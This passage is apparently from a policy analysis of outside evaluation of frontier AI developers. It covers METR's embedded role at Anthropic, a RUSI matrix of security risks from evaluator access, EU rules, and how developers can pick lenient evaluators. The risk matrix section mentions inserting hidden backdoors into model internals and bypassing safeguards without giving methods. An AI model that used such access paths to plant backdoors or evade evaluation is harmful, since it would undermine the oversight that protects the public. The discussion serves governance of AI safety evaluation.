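In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

The objection that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR can publish criticism but can't order the company to stop training a model.

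SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has shown some independence in practice by prominently stating in its November report how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But the investigators of OpenAI's July incident admitted that METR's need for good relations with developers had affected their report.

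Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can meet the financial part of this test by refusing payment, as Transluce has done. But an evaluator who works in the host's office, on the host's computers, with access the host can withdraw, will find the operational part much harder to meet.

A few evaluators are also accumulating secrets from several competing developers. METR has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and studied internal models at Google and Meta earlier in the year. Thieves have already targeted METR. Embedding reduces the risk of leaks by keeping documents on the host's machines, but evaluators still remember what they have read. Using separate staff for each developer would help, as would a waiting period before anyone moves from one developer to another, like the "cool off"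 periods in OpenAI's protocols.

Working on the host's equipment protects the host's secrets better than the evaluator's. A company that controls a laptop can usually see which files its user opens and may be able to read unfinished drafts. Evaluators who bring private test questions should assume that the host can copy them.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The RUSI study examines which kinds of access need the most protection. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, government, civil society and the security industry. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, as well as individual discussions. The study covers closed models and excludes access by government regulators.

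The resulting matrix rates how much each of eight types of access contributes to seven security risks and one possible outcome, the use of a model as a weapon. A rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm and the attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if the contribution is indirect or limited. A high rating therefore doesn't mean an attack is likely.

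| Type of access | High ratings | Medium | Low | Risks or outcomes rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing model internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | Manipulation, safety bypass, use as a weapon, lingering access |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | Stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Reading model internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | Rebuilding the model's abilities, accidental exposure |
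| Prompts and outputs | 1 | 4 | 2 | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lingering access |
| Configuration | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |

"Lingering access" means a login keeps working after the evaluation ends. In the study, the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access, because somebody could insert a hidden backdoor or remove a safeguard, and the change would persist. Access to computing infrastructure is the only type with a rating in every column, and the study describes it as the hardest to detect and revoke.

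The study describes prompts and outputs, along with test data, as the types with the lowest overall risk. This doesn't quite match its matrix, in which configuration has no high ratings, and tools and connections have only two ratings of any kind.

The matrix marks stolen credentials as not applicable to the tools-and-connections category. This gap looks like an oversight, because the category includes API keys and the study elsewhere lists stolen credentials among its risks. The matrix rates the same risk as medium under prompts and outputs. It also has no separate row for a model supplied without its safeguards, which a thief could misuse through prompts alone.

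Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them, so the matrix is more useful as a checklist for drafting access agreements than as a ranking for deciding which requests to refuse.

The study's proposed controls include logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, reviews of session logs, and a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access. The study makes developers responsible for all the technical controls and doesn't make evaluators solely responsible for any control. That is odd, because an evaluator has to secure its own machines whatever the developer does, as the March theft at METR showed.

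The broader recommendations fall into three groups: agree on terms for levels of access, develop shared security standards, and update both as evidence comes in. RUSI's summary of the study lists another recommendation first, that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The study offers much less guidance on how to ensure this when a developer cites security as its reason for refusing access.

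### Binding duties and voluntary ones

Few of these arrangements rest on law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, test them against attack and assess their risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Act does not itself give any particular outside evaluator a right of access.

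The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it. Where appropriate, this includes access to model internals and to versions without safeguards. The Code doesn't specify what is sufficient, so a developer and an evaluator can both cite it in a dispute over access.

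The 2025 text also requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. When outsiders study a model after its release, signatories may not train on the test material without permission, and any delay in publishing the outsiders' findings is generally limited to 30 business days. OpenAI's embedded assessments take place partly before release, so this limit wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

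| Source | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Developers must test models and assess systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, linked to binding duties | Sufficient access for qualified, independent outsiders |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge by companies | Partnership with independent auditors or evaluators |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators |
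| Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Researchers' proposal | Deeper access for stronger conclusions |
| Access agreements | Binding on the two parties | Whatever they negotiate |

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a recently founded group. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare restrictions across reports without piecing them together from blog posts. Developers don't have to accept the standard's conditions, but an evaluator can refuse to work without them.

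Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels. The first, which roughly matches the best current practice, is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the second, auditors see more nonpublic information and examine the company's wider practices. The third and fourth move towards continuous checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

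METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to the second level, while a six-week review of selected tests is closer to the first, so calling both "embedded" hides this difference.

### Who gets to examine whom

Stricter security rules can reduce the number of evaluators as well as the number of leaks. Suppose that meeting a developer's requirements costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure). That is 1% of an evaluator's $30 million budget, but 30% of a university group's $1 million budget. The university group might be unable to afford this, even if it has the best expert on a particular biological risk.

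The EU Code has a related weakness. It excuses a signatory from outside evaluation if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, though the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A company that sets very demanding security requirements, even in good faith, is more likely to find nobody who meets them and so to be excused.

Developers can also influence results by choosing their evaluator. A company can read evaluators' past reports and invite the most lenient one, without anybody behaving dishonestly. If two out of ten qualified evaluators are lenient, a company that chooses freely can always get one of them, whereas a random draw would pick one only 20% of the time. OpenAI's right to approve individual members of the evaluator's staff gives it a second way to select who tests its models. Screening for security risks and conflicts of interest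 is reasonable, but OpenAI should have to give the evaluator a reason for each rejection, and the evaluator should be able to publish the number of rejections.

Accreditation could address both problems. An independent body would check an evaluator's security and expertise once, and every developer would accept the result. Small groups would avoid repeating the process for each company, and a developer could no longer use its own standard to exclude a critic. The body could also assign evaluators to companies. It would need funding that doesn't come from developers. Its requirements should depend on the access involved, because a group that only sends prompts to a public model doesn't need the same protection as one that can change a model's weights.

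Small evaluators could lower the cost further by sharing a secure site with protected hardware, much like the pilot facility in the ICML proposal. If ten groups split a $1 million annual bill, each would pay $100,000, a third of the cost in the earlier example. But one break-in could expose all ten groups' questions and several developers' models. The site would therefore have to keep each project separate, and it shouldn't be the only place where evaluators can work.

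Incident notification needs the least new infrastructure. Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require it, and suggest that the industry share warning signs of attacks on evaluators' access. They say this sharing could be modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content.

An evaluator that reports a break-in risks losing the access its work depends on, so it has a reason to stay quiet. Contracts could counter this by setting a short deadline for reporting breaches and treating a concealed breach much more severely than a reported one. The same deadline should apply to developers, since an evaluator needs to know quickly if somebody has stolen its test questions from a developer's servers.
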